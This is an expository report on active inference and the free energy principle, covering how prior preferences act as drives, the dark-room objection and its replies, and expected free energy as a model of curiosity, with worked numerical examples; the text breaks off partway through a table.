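# Drives derived from active inference and predictive processing

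## Surprise, free energy and goals written as predictions

Active inference is a mathematical account that treats perception, learning and action as one process, in which an agent keeps its observations close to what it expects. It grew out of neuroscience in the 2000s, mainly through the work of Karl Friston at University College London. Researchers have used it to model eye movements, reading, navigation and addiction, and to build artificial agents. It has no separate reward signal, unlike most theories of motivated behavior, in which an agent does what has brought reward before or what it calculates will bring reward. An active inference agent holds a probability distribution over its future observations and acts to bring about the ones it considers likely. Proponents argue that curiosity, the upkeep of the body and self-preservation all follow from this. Whether they do depends on what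 the distribution contains and where its contents come from.

### Three claims that share a vocabulary

Writers on the subject often conflate a theory of the brain, a way of modeling agents and a claim about everything that persists. The three have different histories and need different evidence.

Predictive processing is the theory that the brain continually predicts its own sensory input, compares the prediction with what arrives, and uses the difference, the prediction error, to correct its picture of the world. Hermann von Helmholtz anticipated the idea in the 1860s, when he described perception as an unconscious inference from sensations to their causes. In 1999 Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard turned it into a working model of the visual cortex, in which higher areas send predictions down and lower areas send prediction errors back. Neuroscientists call that scheme predictive coding. *Information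 as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026), a work on the links between theories of the brain, distinguishes predictive coding from the looser Bayesian brain hypothesis, under which the brain combines prior beliefs with evidence by the rules of probability, however its neurons do so.

Active inference adds action as another way to close the gap between what an animal expects and what it observes. An animal that expects warmth but feels cold can revise its estimate of the temperature, or it can move into the sun. *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?* (Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel, 2009) gave an early statement of the idea, while *Habits and goals in synergy* (2023) credits it to papers that Friston and others published in 2010 and 2017. According to *Resilience and active inference*, the name can mean a general theory of how intelligent systems work, but people who build simulations usually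 use it for a particular family of models with discrete states and discrete time steps.

The free energy principle is the most general of the three claims. Friston and colleagues proposed it in 2006 as a principle of brain function, and Friston presented it in 2010 as a unified theory of the brain. *Life as we know it* (Friston, 2013) extended it to any randomly fluctuating system that keeps returning to the same range of states and has a Markov blanket, a statistical boundary between the system and its surroundings. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) describes the principle as an answer to the question of what things must do if they exist. It compares the principle to that of least action in physics, in that both are general mathematical descriptions that no experiment could refute. A theorist makes a refutable claim only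 by committing to a specific model of a specific creature.

Evidence for one claim does not automatically support the others. *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?* (Gershman, 2019) examines how Friston and colleagues derive predictive coding from the principle and finds that they need four extra assumptions. The brain's model must be hierarchical, and its beliefs must be separate bell curves for separate quantities. A quadratic approximation must replace the true free energy, and the brain must update its beliefs in small steps that reduce this approximation. Recordings of prediction errors in the visual cortex therefore test the principle and these assumptions together, and they do not settle whether a drive to survive follows from the principle itself. An engineer can also use active inference to build a robot without holding any view about brains or about what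 it takes for a thing to persist.

### Surprise and the model behind it

In this literature, the surprise of an observation o is −ln p(o), where p(o) is the probability that the agent's model gives to o. Surprise is measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. An observation that the model treats as certain has a surprise of 0 nats, one with even odds has 0.69, and one with a probability of 1 in 20 has 3.0. Da Costa, Parr and colleagues (2020) add in *Active Inference on Discrete State-Spaces*, a technical synthesis of the field, that the agent need not feel anything when surprise is high.

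Surprise depends on the model as much as on the event. Being under water is unsurprising for a fish and extremely surprising for a cat. The model is a generative model, an account of how hidden states of the world and the body produce observations. It combines a prior p(s), the probability of each hidden state s before any evidence, with a likelihood p(o|s), the probability of each observation o in each state. In an example that Da Costa and colleagues use, a sensation of warmth is the observation and the temperature of a nearby heat source is the hidden state. Hidden states can also include where the agent is, what its stomach holds, and whether a predator is near.

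To calculate the surprise of an observation exactly, the agent would have to add up p(o|s)p(s) over every hidden state that might have produced it. A real animal's environment has far too many possible states for this. Friston and colleagues addressed the problem with a method from physics and machine learning, in which the agent uses a second quantity that it can compute.

### Why free energy never falls below surprise

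That quantity is variational free energy, which has nothing directly to do with the free energy of thermodynamics. It depends on the observation and on q(s), the agent's current belief about the hidden states, however rough that belief may be. Its definition is the average, under q, of ln[q(s)/p(o,s)], where p(o,s) is the probability that the model gives to the observation and the state together. Since p(o,s) equals p(s|o) times p(o), the proof that free energy is never below surprise takes two lines:

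F = KL[q(s) || p(s|o)] − ln p(o)

KL[q(s) || p(s|o)] ≥ 0, and so F ≥ −ln p(o)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. It is zero when the two are the same and positive otherwise. Here it compares the agent's belief with p(s|o), the belief that Bayes' rule would give after the observation. The second term is surprise, so free energy is surprise plus a penalty for any difference between those two beliefs.

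A small example shows both terms. An animal in long grass hears a rustle. Its model assigns a prior probability of 0.1 to a snake and 0.9 to wind alone, and the probability of a rustle is 0.8 if there is a snake and 0.2 if there is only wind. The total probability of a rustle is therefore 0.08 + 0.18 = 0.26, which makes its surprise 1.35 nats. If the animal ignores the evidence and keeps its belief in a snake at 0.1, its free energy is 1.47 nats. If it revises that belief to 0.31, the value given by Bayes' rule, the penalty falls to zero and free energy drops to 1.35. Revising the belief further cannot lower free energy, but the animal can still lower it by moving on if it then hears nothing, because silence has a probability of 0.74 under the same model and a surprise of only 0.30.

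Da Costa and colleagues also write free energy as complexity minus accuracy. Complexity is how far a belief has moved from the prior, and accuracy is how well the belief fits the evidence. Raising the probability of a snake in the grass from 0.1 to 0.31 adds 0.16 nats of complexity but cuts the misfit from 1.47 to 1.18 nats, so the change lowers free energy overall.

Perception of this kind is ordinary Bayesian inference, and it does not by itself give the agent any goals. Gershman shows that when an agent cannot act and can hold any belief, minimizing free energy gives the same result as Bayes' rule, so the free energy principle makes no distinct predictions about that agent. Its predictions differ once a modeler restricts the agent's possible beliefs to keep the calculation manageable. In one of Gershman's examples, an agent that has to treat a person's height and weight as unrelated makes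 systematic errors about people.

### How a prediction becomes a goal

The same probabilities also account for wanting. Suppose an animal's model gives "fed" a probability of 0.95 and "starving" a probability of 0.05. The animal's surprise is then 0.05 nats when it is fed and 3.0 nats when it is starving. If a starving animal acts to keep surprise low and knows that eating will make it fed, it eats, even though no part of its model labels food as good.

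Swapping the two numbers leaves the rules for revising beliefs and choosing actions unchanged, but being fed now has a surprise of 3.0 nats, so an animal that follows those rules starves itself. The drive to eat therefore comes from the two numbers, since the mathematics supplies only a tendency to bring about whatever the model rates as likely.

A probability used in this way is a prior preference. Da Costa and colleagues liken it to an optimism bias, in which the agent rates the sensations it prefers as more likely than a neutral forecast would. Murray-Smith, Williamson and Stein (2024), in *Active Inference and Human-Computer Interaction*, note that the technical term "surprise" then comes to mean both unexpected and undesirable, giving the example of a person "surprised" to find a body temperature of 35°C.

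A prediction that serves as a goal, however, must resist evidence that would change an ordinary prediction. Suppose the hungry animal learned its 0.95 by counting, starting from 19 days fed and 1 day starving. After a famine of 30 days, the count would be 19 to 31. "Starving" would then have a probability of 0.62, and the animal would begin to seek it out. Da Costa and colleagues avoid this result by assuming that creatures are born with fundamental preferences, such as a body temperature near 37°C and certain levels of oxygen and glucose. They give these preferences, which they call "hardcoded", infinite precision, so that no experience can alter them. This is a reasonable assumption about animals, but it concerns one particular set of preferences, and the rule for minimizing free energy would work equally well with another.

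Gershman points out that treating goals as predictions rests on the postulate that the utility of an outcome equals the logarithm of its prior probability. A theorist can always choose probabilities to suit the utilities by raising e to the power of each utility, then scaling the results so that they add up to 1. For example, if an animal values being fed at 2.94 units more than starving, the probabilities are 0.95 for being fed and 0.05 for starving. If the probabilities had to match actual expectations, the postulate would be implausible, since a person born into poverty may rightly expect to go without basic goods and not want to. Gershman concludes that, to the extent that theorists can choose the probabilities this way, active inference is standard decision theory in a different notation, and that it makes distinctive predictions about preference only where what an animal expects differs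 from what it values.

Proponents accept much of the equivalence but draw a different conclusion from it. Friston, Adams and Montague (2012) argue in *What is value* that prior beliefs can specify any optimal policy. They see this as an advance because they consider theories of reward circular, with optimal behavior defined as whatever maximizes value and value defined as whatever optimal behavior maximizes. Prior beliefs at least have an origin that researchers can study. Learning shapes them within a lifetime, and natural selection shapes them across generations, since ancestors who were often starving left few descendants.

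That reply has some force for animals. It explains where the 0.95 came from, but it does so by appealing to selection, which a biologist who spoke of reward could do equally well. For an artificial agent, a programmer usually set the number. *A neuro-inspired computational framework for AGI*, a proposal for building general artificial intelligence using active inference, contrasts reinforcement learning, where reward comes from outside, with active inference, where goals are prior beliefs inside the agent. This contrast concerns where the goal is stored and leaves open who chose it. And if prior beliefs can express any policy, successfully modeling a behavior in these terms is weak evidence that the behavior follows from the framework.

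### Two early demonstrations

Simulations that Friston and colleagues ran in 2009 illustrate this, although their purpose was to show that an agent can manage without reward. In one, they gave an agent the expectation that it would move along a Lorenz attractor, a looping path through three dimensions that never quite repeats. Nothing in the agent's surroundings moved that way, and without acting the agent would have drifted to a standstill. With action switched on, it traced the path and kept to it even when an outside force pushed it. The agent had a "drive" to follow the attractor only because its designers had written that movement into its expectations.

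The other simulation used the mountain-car problem, a standard exercise in control theory. A car must park near the top of a hill that is too steep for its engine, so it has to back up the opposite slope first to gain momentum. Friston and colleagues chose a desired distribution of positions and speeds, centered on the parking place. They then built an artificial landscape whose forces carried the car there from any starting point. Over 16 trials in that landscape, the agent learned to expect its dynamics without acting. When it was returned to the original hill and allowed to act, it reversed, gathered speed and climbed to the goal.

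"Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?" stresses that its method never invokes reward or value. This is right in the narrow sense, but the paper also acknowledges that the controlled landscape carries an implicit cost function. The researchers set the goal when they chose the distribution. The detour was also part of the training, since paths in the artificial landscape already led away from the summit before they led toward it.

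The same experiments show that an expectation's effect depends on its precision as well as its content. Precision is the reliability that a model assigns to a signal or belief, and it determines whether the agent removes an error by acting or by revising its beliefs. In the Lorenz simulation, the expected random deviation was only 0.00034, so the agent could hardly remove its errors by revising its beliefs and had to move. When the experimenters lowered the precision of the car's expectations step by step, the car first rocked back and forth more than necessary, then wavered at the bottom of the valley, and finally stayed there under gravity, although its goal was still the summit.

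### What a designer has to supply

Most of the simulations that support the claims about drives use the narrower kind of active inference, which has discrete states. *Simulating Emotions*, which models how agents learn concepts for their own feelings, lists the parts of a discrete-state model, which are conventionally labelled with letters.

| Part | What it contains | Who fills it in |
|---|---|---|
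| Likelihood (A) | The probability of each observation in each hidden state | The modeler; the agent may refine it by learning |
| Transitions (B) | The probability of each next state, given the present state and the action | The modeler; the agent may refine it by learning |
| Preferences (C) | The probability of each outcome, read as a goal | The modeler, who usually takes them from the task or from biology |
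| Initial beliefs (D) | The probability of each hidden state at the start | The modeler; the agent may refine them by learning |
| Policies, with habits (E) | The sequences of actions open to the agent, and how likely each is from habit alone | The modeler lists the sequences; habits can grow with repetition |

The agent infers which state it is in, predicts where each policy would lead, and scores the policies by their expected free energy, which combines expected information gain with expected agreement with its preferences. It then favors the policies with the best scores.

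*Computational Phenotyping in Psychiatry* includes a worked example that shows how much the modeler writes by hand. The subject starts in the middle of a small maze and can go to a left arm, a right arm or a place where a cue shows which arm is more likely to have the reward. Four locations and two possible arrangements of the reward make eight hidden states, and there are seven possible observations, so the likelihood is a table of 56 probabilities. Each of the four moves needs its own transition table. The modeler also decides that a reward is much more probable in the indicated arm and that the subject cannot leave an arm once it has entered. Finally, the modeler gives the subject a strong preference for a reward and a strong dislike of an arm without one, and these preferences are its entire motivation for entering either arm.

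*Active Inference* (Parr, Pezzulo and Friston, 2022), the field's main textbook, devotes a chapter to a recipe for designing models. *Introducing ActiveInference.jl*, which describes a software library for these simulations, names the likelihood and the transitions as the only inputs a user must provide, so preferences are optional. The equations also allow an agent whose preferences give every outcome the same probability. Such an agent might still look around because of expected free energy, but it would have no reason to eat.

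### When a drive counts as derived

Gershman complains that unifying theories make it hard to tell which assumption is responsible for a model's success. The same difficulty arises with drives. From here on, this report classifies them by a criterion that does not come from the active-inference literature. A drive is derived if it appears regardless of the preferences and model the agent is given, and built in if changing either one removes or reverses it.

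By this standard, hunger is built in, because swapping 0.95 and 0.05 turned it into its opposite. Updating beliefs on evidence is derived, because the animal's free energy falls as its belief approaches the one given by Bayes' rule, whatever the animal prefers and whatever numbers its model uses for snakes and wind in the grass.

Much interesting behavior lies between the two. An agent without a built-in preference for keys will still pick one up if it prefers something behind a locked door and its model records that the key opens the door and that there is no easier way to get through. It will leave the key where it is if it prefers nothing behind the door. Such a drive is conditional, meaning that it appears under conditions that one can state without naming the drive's own aim. Without that restriction, hunger would count as conditional too, on the condition that the agent prefers to be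 fed.

The test varies the agent's preferences and model but holds the objective fixed. A theorist could therefore write a drive into the objective, and it would survive every such change and count as derived even though someone had chosen it. Of the drives that proponents claim, curiosity is the most open to this suspicion.

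## The dark-room objection and what the replies add

An agent that only minimizes surprise seems to have no reason to explore. It could predict its sensations almost perfectly in a dark, silent, unchanging room, so it should go in and stay until it starves. Animals don't behave this way, and critics call this mismatch the dark-room problem. Each of the standard answers explains why the agent would leave, but only by adding something to surprise minimization.

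### Surprise depends on who is in the room

*Free-energy minimization and the dark-room problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) sets out the problem as a conversation between a physicist (Friston), an information theorist (Thornton) and a philosopher (Clark). Thornton begins with a dilemma about where an agent's probabilities come from. If the agent counts how often it has had each sensation, it does best to find the least stimulating place available and never move. If theorists may give the agent any model they like, they can always choose one that makes a dark room surprising, but then the claim that animals minimize surprise is true by definition.

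Friston accepts that surprise depends on the model and does not consider this a problem. A dark room is unsurprising only to an agent that evolution or development has fitted to live in one. He points out that some animals do live in caves. An animal that expects rich surroundings will find the room surprising and leave.

Suppose, for illustration, that an animal sees eight different things outdoors, all equally often. If its probabilities match what each place offers, every sight outdoors has a surprise of 2.08 nats and constant darkness has zero. Suppose instead that evolution has fixed the animal's probabilities at 0.05 for darkness and 0.95 for the eight sights together. Darkness then has a surprise of 3.0 nats and each sight only 2.13, so the animal goes out.

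The result is fragile, however. An animal that distinguished twenty outdoor sights would give each a probability of 0.0475 and a surprise of 3.05 nats. The dark room would again be the least surprising option, even though the animal's model still predicted being outdoors 95 percent of the time. An agent like this will leave the room only if its model rates darkness as less likely than each particular thing it might meet outside.

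Thornton makes a similar point with four imaginary robots with cameras in a football stadium. All of them minimize surprise, but they calculate probabilities differently. When a blob of pink pixels appears in the picture, one robot crashes into a barrier while trying to sharpen the blob's edges. Another does nothing because it rates blobs as unremarkable. A third avoids plain color and wanders until it finds a tartan flag, and the last recognizes a pink elephant on the pitch and flees. Clark answers that natural selection would narrow the possibilities, since only robots that behaved usefully would survive. That is plausible, but selection then determines how the robots behave.

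Clark's own worry is that for some species the best life might be in a dark place full of food, and he sees nothing in the theory that settles which way of life, or which stretch of time, an agent should be judged by. Friston replies that for any given environment exactly one model has the lowest free energy. Clark objects that a wood supports many animals, each adapted in its own way, and doubts that any one of them is the optimal inhabitant. Friston answers that one could in principle rank the woodland creatures by their average surprise over time. Such a ranking would compare creatures that already have different needs and senses, so it would not answer Clark's question about where those needs and senses came from.

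Baltieri and Buckley (2019), in *The dark room problem in predictive processing and active inference*, studied the problem with a simulated agent. They traced it mainly to an assumption inherited from older theories of cognition, that agents should have accurate models of the world. If they are right, an agent escapes the room because its model is skewed in a useful direction. The first of the two replies published in 2020 develops this idea.

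### Optimistic predictions

The problem returned in 2020 in an exchange of letters in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*. Sun and Firestone (2020) opened the exchange with *The Dark Room Problem*, which rejects the most natural answer, that the agent would get hungry and leave. They borrow the point from the philosopher Colin Klein, who noted that hunger in a dark room is easy to predict: "I will get more and more hungry, and then die." If the agent minimizes only prediction error, a perfectly predicted death by starvation gives it nothing to correct.

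Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020) reply in *Controlled Optimism* that an animal's model keeps predicting adequate glucose, even throughout a famine, instead of neutrally predicting its own decline. The longer the animal stays in the room, the further its glucose falls below the predicted level, and it can remove this error only by finding food. The prediction of adequate glucose is the prior preference for being fed described in the previous section, and it does get the animal out of the room.

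Sun and Firestone had already raised a difficulty for predictions of this kind, which must resist evidence to work as goals. A thirsty person may expect to drink, yet people readily give up that expectation when they learn that the water is unsafe, keep a religious fast or go on hunger strike. Theorists could add each exception to the prediction, but nobody is born knowing about fasting rituals, and a long enough list of exceptions would describe what people do without explaining it.

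Van de Cruys and his coauthors base their answer on precision, which can vary between predictions and over time. Some bodily predictions have high precision from birth. Others gain it through repetition, as habits do, or from parents and peers. In a hunger striker, a political expectation temporarily has more precision than the signals from the stomach. Precision can also fall. A child who thinks of herself as a math whiz and then does badly may stop treating this belief as a goal and revise it like any other. They argue that the brain learns when to act and when to revise because its generative model includes expectations about when to do each.

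This answers the charge that action-guiding predictions would have to be rigid, but it leaves open what raises the precision of the right prediction at the right time. Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum (2024), in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, warn that if the agent adjusts its precisions as it sees fit, the theory has put a second agent with its own motives inside the first.

Sun and Firestone's second letter, *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, adds to the dark room a drip with the right balance of electrolytes, a thermostat, and whatever else the body needs. In this "Homeostatic Room" every bodily prediction comes true, so an agent that was optimistic only about its body would have no reason to leave. Sun and Firestone think most people would still want to leave.

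A defender of predictive processing could say that people also optimistically predict seeing friends and going on hikes. Sun and Firestone object that what counts as an optimistic prediction depends on what a person wants. One person looks forward to a feast with friends, while an ascetic looks forward to a day of solitary meditation. Predictive processing was supposed to replace desires with predictions, but on their view it can't specify the right predictions without appealing to desires. They also reject the suggestion that evolution determines which predictions are optimistic, because the ascetic's way of life conflicts with her evolved drives.

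"Controlled Optimism" answers part of this charge. An ascetic may have learned her expectations from a teacher or a religious community, and a psychologist could trace that history without mentioning desires. Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld (2024), in *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing*, defend a related answer, starting from the idea that the brain gives certain predictions priority over others. But a prediction that has priority over the evidence, and that a person acts to fulfill, functions as a desire. The answer explains how such states might arise by giving the agent a different set of them for each way of life. On this account, an agent leaves the Homeostatic Room only if it has a preference for company, or for hiking, in addition to the one for food.

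### Predicting what one hopes to avoid

Optimistic predictions are convenient because the agent expects what it wants. Sun and Firestone's other objection concerns cases where people expect something they don't want. Before a night out, a person who knows herself well predicts that she will drink too much, so she brings less cash and asks her friends to keep an eye on her. If predictions drive people to fulfill them, her forecast should make her drink more, and her friends, who now expect it too, should encourage her. Likewise, someone who expects a stock-market crash does not try to cause one, and voters who think their candidate will lose do not start canvassing for the opponent.

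Sun and Firestone consider two replies. She may not know what she really predicts, but that would require her to be implausibly ignorant of her own mind. Or she may predict "I will drink too much or I will prevent it", but then the theory does not limit which alternatives a prediction may include.

Junker and colleagues have since made a better answer possible by distinguishing two theories that are both called predictive processing. In the older one, which they call optimistic predictive processing, the agent uses a single kind of prediction both to forecast what will happen and to drive action. In the newer one, which they date to a 2015 paper by Friston and others on expected free energy, the agent stores its preferred outcomes separately from its beliefs about how the world works. In the discrete-state models of the previous section, the preferred outcomes are the preferences (C), and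 the beliefs are the likelihood (A) and the transitions (B).

To show that the separation matters, Junker and colleagues describe an agent that prefers to see red. It explores its surroundings, finds only blue and correctly comes to expect blue, but its preference for red doesn't change. They conclude that the agent has beliefs and desires in the ordinary sense, because it updates its beliefs on evidence and uses its desires to choose what to do.

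Separating forecasts from preferences also solves the drinker's problem. Suppose she expects an 80 percent chance of drinking too much if she carries a full wallet and a 30 percent chance if she carries little cash, while her preferences give drinking too much a probability of 0.05. Measured against those preferences, the average surprise is 2.41 nats with a full wallet and 0.93 with little cash, so she leaves the money at home. If her forecast of 0.8 also had to serve as her goal, the average surprise would be 0.50 nats with a full wallet and 1.19 with little cash, and she would take the money. The disaster that Sun and Firestone describe therefore affects only the version of the theory in which the same probability is both forecast and goal.

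Some proponents would resist the conclusion that the agent now has desires. Junker and colleagues quote a passage from the textbook *Active Inference* in which a preference for a course of action is simply a belief about what the agent expects to do. They respond that "belief" in this literature means any probability distribution, and that a distribution's role depends on its place in the system. The distribution over preferred outcomes behaves like a desire, because it is the standard for choosing actions and does not change when the agent learns about its surroundings. They argue that proponents must either rely on predictions alone and leave parts of human action unexplained, or explain those parts and accept states that work like desires.

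The newer models solve the pessimistic-prediction problem by storing preferences separately from predictions, which means giving up the claim that first made the problem seem pressing. This is a considerable loss for the theory of drives, because evolution, experience or a programmer then has to supply the preferences.

### Curiosity and the question of how long

The second reply appeals to learning. *Curious Inferences* (Seth, Millidge and colleagues, 2020) argues that an agent has to keep its surprise low over a long future as well as now. To do that, it has to learn about its surroundings, which it cannot do from inside the dark room. Going out may raise its prediction errors for a while, but what it learns will help it avoid larger ones later. Formally, the agent minimizes expected free energy, which includes a reward for observations likely to change its beliefs.

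This reply deals with the Homeostatic Room better than bodily optimism does, because an agent with every physical need met would still leave if it expected to learn something useful elsewhere. It might return once it had learned all it could about the outside. It would then get no more reward for information, and only its preferences could keep it from staying in the room permanently.

Sun and Firestone object that the reply never specifies how long the long run is. It could be a day, a lifetime or the history of a species, and the choice can reverse the agent's behavior. Suppose, in another invented case, that an agent staying in the room accumulates 0.5 nats of surprise an hour because it cannot foresee every noise from outside. If it explores, it accumulates 2 nats an hour for three hours and 0.1 an hour afterward, since it then understands the noises. Over 12 hours, staying adds up to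 6.0 nats and exploring to 6.9, so an agent that plans half a day ahead remains in the dark. Over 24 hours the totals are 12.0 and 8.1, so an otherwise identical agent that plans a full day ahead leaves.

In 2012, Clark asked what determines the interval over which free energy is averaged. Friston replied that the average is lowest if free energy is as low as possible at every moment, so an agent can minimize it from moment to moment while evolution supplies suitable expectations. The later answer from Seth and his coauthors relies on the agent accepting more prediction error now to have less later. The two answers fit poorly together, because an agent that minimized error at every moment would never make that trade.

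Working models do have a definite horizon, because the modeler decides how many steps each policy contains. Seth and colleagues add that researchers can formalize expected free energy in several ways and test which one best describes real agents. Such tests might show how far ahead a rat plans. But researchers would have to add that horizon to the theory from observation, so they can answer the objection for each particular model but not from the general principle.

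Long horizons are also poorly suited to some dangers. In *Predictive Processing*, an unpublished letter about the exchange, Klein (2020) points out that survival problems are often urgent and that an answer in the long run is no use when a lion is approaching. He doubts that a system that tests and corrects hypotheses would be fast enough. He argues that if only the error travels upward in the brain, a very detailed error signal saves no capacity compared with sending the full signal, while a crude one takes many rounds of correction to identify what is there. His argument is about brain mechanisms, so it counts against predictive processing more than against an engineer's use of active inference.

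Sun and Firestone give more weight to behavior that seems to serve no long-term prediction. People replay favorite songs and reread poems they know by heart, though they have little left to learn from them. A terminally ill patient may take a trip she has always dreamed of, though she will not live long enough to benefit from what she learns. Seth and colleagues concede that their approach will perhaps not explain roller-coaster rides and poetry "in the details", but they describe such behavior as rare, while Sun and Firestone regard it as central to human life. A modeler can always add a preference for familiar songs, but the reward for information does not produce one.

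The dark-room problem also arises in engineering. *Free Energy Projective Simulation (FEPS)* (2024) describes a learning agent that, in one phase of its training, prefers the transitions its world model is most certain about. The paper notes that under the usual rule for choosing actions, this agent would choose the actions that taught it least and stay in the part of its environment it could already predict. The designers avoid this by setting a scaling parameter so that the agent selects actions expected to improve its model.

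### The spider and the coral

Both replies assume that leaving the room eventually benefits the animal, either by feeding it or by sparing it later surprises. In *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, Godfrey-Smith (2025) describes animals that get neither benefit from leaving. He was commenting on Seth's *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), and he objects to Seth's use of predictive processing to explain more than perception.

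A male funnel-web spider spends almost all his life in a den, where he ambushes passing prey. The den is close to a real Homeostatic Room, since it is safe and the food comes to him. But no female will come to him, so to mate he has to go out and face the uncertainties outside. Staying in for another day always reduces surprise. Yet if some males always stayed in and others risked going out, only those that went out would leave descendants.

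Seth answers the ordinary dark-room problem in his book *Being You* by saying that living things must let some things change so that others can stay the same. An animal burns energy and moves about, for instance, to keep its temperature steady. Godfrey-Smith replies that reproduction does not keep anything the same for the spider, who was already fine in his den. Curiosity does not obviously solve the problem either. The spider might learn a great deal outside, but if he never met a female, he would fail to reproduce, just as he would have if he had stayed in his den.

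The natural defense is that evolution makes the male expect to be elsewhere once he is mature. Friston argued more generally in 2012 that evolution equips agents with prior beliefs that define what is surprising. If the mature male's model assigned a probability of 0.95 to wandering and 0.05 to sitting in the den, the den would become the surprising place and he would leave, so the defense does describe the spider's behavior.

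It works, though, for the same reason that swapping two probabilities in the previous section made an animal starve. A male that expects to wander and one that expects to stay can follow the rule for minimizing surprise equally well. Biologists can explain that living males expect to wander because their fathers mated. A father's success at keeping his surprise low matters to this explanation only insofar as it kept him alive long enough to mate.

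Some proponents would say that natural selection is a form of prediction. *The Problems with Prediction*, a philosophical study of the dark-room debate, discusses Hobson and Friston's proposal that each generation amounts to a Bayesian update. The two processes do have the same mathematical form. Bayes' rule multiplies a hypothesis's prior probability by how well it predicted the evidence, relative to the average. A simple model of selection multiplies a type's share of the population by how many offspring it left, relative to the average. Reproductive success takes the place of predictive success, so a lineage that "predicts" well in this sense is just one that has left many descendants.

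Godfrey-Smith makes the same objection in words. He argues that "prediction" becomes a metaphor once theorists attribute it to the population instead of the animal. He credits the philosopher Paul Griffiths with the further point that this places no constraint on how individuals behave, because whatever animals do, if they have descendants, someone can say that their lineage predicted it.

His other example is harder for the defense to handle. Corals and some other marine animals release their eggs and sperm into the sea when they detect certain cues, and fertilization can follow if others of the species do so at the same time. A coral never finds out whether it timed this well, and good timing does not make its later sensations any smoother. A coral that inherits the right response to the cue and one that inherits a response a day too late both do exactly what their models expect, with equally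 low surprise, but only the first is likely to have offspring. For the spider, a defender could at least point to the moment when he finds a female and his expectation comes true, but the coral has no such moment.

Inherited expectations also lag behind changes in circumstances. "The Problems with Prediction" quotes Gershman and Nathaniel Daw asking whether the first amphibian to leave the water should have dived back in, since a model based on its ancestors' lives would have led it to expect water. The reply in the same work is that deeper expectations, such as having enough to eat, can outweigh more specific ones. This may be right for the amphibian, if there was food on land. But the spider's den already satisfies his deeper expectations about food and safety, so only an expectation specific to mating would make him leave.

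Godfrey-Smith considers one more defense, which replaces low surprise with low variance in the number of offspring. Evolutionary models show that selection can favor genes whose carriers reproduce at a steady rate. But a risky strategy can still do better if its successes are large enough. A male who never leaves his den also has the lowest possible variance, because he never has any offspring.

### The drives each reply brings in

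An agent that only minimizes surprise tends to go where its model is least often wrong, and has no reason to prefer living to a well-predicted death. The optimistic reply adds hunger, thirst and the other bodily needs, which are built in by the previous section's standard because changing the agent's preferences removes them. To cover people, it must also add sociability, a taste for music and whatever else would make someone leave the Homeostatic Room. These additions have to be separate from ordinary expectations, because a person can expect to drink too much without wanting to.

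Seth and colleagues' reply adds curiosity and a time horizon long enough for exploration to be worthwhile. Curiosity is arguably the most general addition, since an agent can have it without preferring any particular outcome. But it comes from choosing expected free energy as the objective, and it fades when there is nothing left to learn.

Neither reply supplies a drive to reproduce. A designer could add one as another preference, and natural selection has in effect done so for the spider, although that drive leads him to risk the safety that his other preferences would protect. An agent with only bodily needs and curiosity might leave its den for food or information, but it would have no reason to look for a mate.

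## How expected free energy makes an agent seek information

An agent chooses among policies by their expected free energy, preferring lower values. Unlike variational free energy, which concerns an observation the agent already has, expected free energy concerns observations it has not made yet, so the agent has to average over everything a policy might lead it to see. This average includes a reward for information, which Seth and colleagues relied on in their reply to the dark-room problem and which proponents treat as the mathematical form of curiosity.

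### From free energy to expected free energy

Variational free energy, split into three parts and averaged under the agent's current belief q(s), is:

F = average of [ln q(s) − ln p(s|o) − ln p(o)]

Expected free energy, written G, has three corresponding parts for each policy π:

G(π) = average of [ln q(s|π) − ln q(s|o,π) − ln p(o|C)]

Here q(s|π) is the agent's forecast of the hidden state if it follows the policy, q(s|o,π) is the belief it would hold about that state after also seeing o, and p(o|C) is the prior preference for o. The average is now over pairs of states and observations, each weighted by how likely the agent thinks it is.

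In F, the first two parts add up to the penalty for departing from Bayes' rule, which is never negative. In G, they add up to zero or less, because G averages over pairs of states and observations. The states in these pairs follow the updated belief q(s|o,π), so on average the updated belief gives them a log probability at least as high as the forecast does. An expected change of belief therefore lowers G.

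*Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (Tinker, Doya and Tani, 2025) describes the resulting tension in its agents, which update their models to keep changes of belief small but choose actions to make those changes large. The next section discusses whether this reversal follows from minimizing surprise or only from how theorists define G.

Grouping the three parts gives the information form of expected free energy, where E stands for the average:

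G(π) = − E[KL[q(s|o,π) || q(s|π)]] − E[ln p(o|C)]

The first average is the expected information gain, or epistemic value, which measures how much the agent expects its beliefs to change. The second is the expected log preference, or pragmatic value. Both have minus signs, so a policy has lower expected free energy, and is therefore favored, if it is informative, leads to preferred outcomes, or both. *Active inference and epistemic value* (Friston, Rigoli and colleagues, 2015) used this split to treat exploration and goal pursuit as parts of one quantity.

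The other standard form comes from Bayes' rule, by which q(s|o,π) equals p(o|s) times q(s|π), divided by q(o|π), the predicted probability of the observation. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives:

ln q(s|π) − ln q(s|o,π) = ln q(o|π) − ln p(o|s)

Substituting the right-hand side into the definition of G produces the risk form:

G(π) = KL[q(o|π) || p(o|C)] + E[H[p(o|s)]]

Risk, the divergence in this formula, measures how far the outcomes the agent predicts are from those it prefers. Ambiguity, the remaining term, is the average entropy H of the observations in each state, which is how unpredictable they would be even if the agent knew the state. An agent that minimizes ambiguity prefers a well-lit room to a foggy one, because what it sees in the light depends more closely on what is there.

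The two forms always agree if the agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule exactly. If it uses an approximation, they can differ slightly.

### Looking before eating

Suppose that food is on the left or the right with equal probability, and that an animal can consult a cue that is right 90 percent of the time. The animal's uncertainty before looking is ln 2, or 0.693 nats. Whichever way the cue points, the animal then assigns a 90 percent probability to that side, which leaves an uncertainty of 0.325 nats. Looking is therefore worth 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368 nats of information.

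To compare the two forms, suppose the animal can see one of four things: the cue pointing left, the cue pointing right, a blank wall, or food. For now it has no preference among them, so each sight has a preference of 0.25 and a log preference of −1.386. It can look at the cue or at the wall.

| Quantity, in nats | Look at the cue | Look at the wall |
|---|---|---|
| Expected information gain | 0.368 | 0 |
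| Expected log preference | −1.386 | −1.386 |
| Risk | 0.693 | 1.386 |
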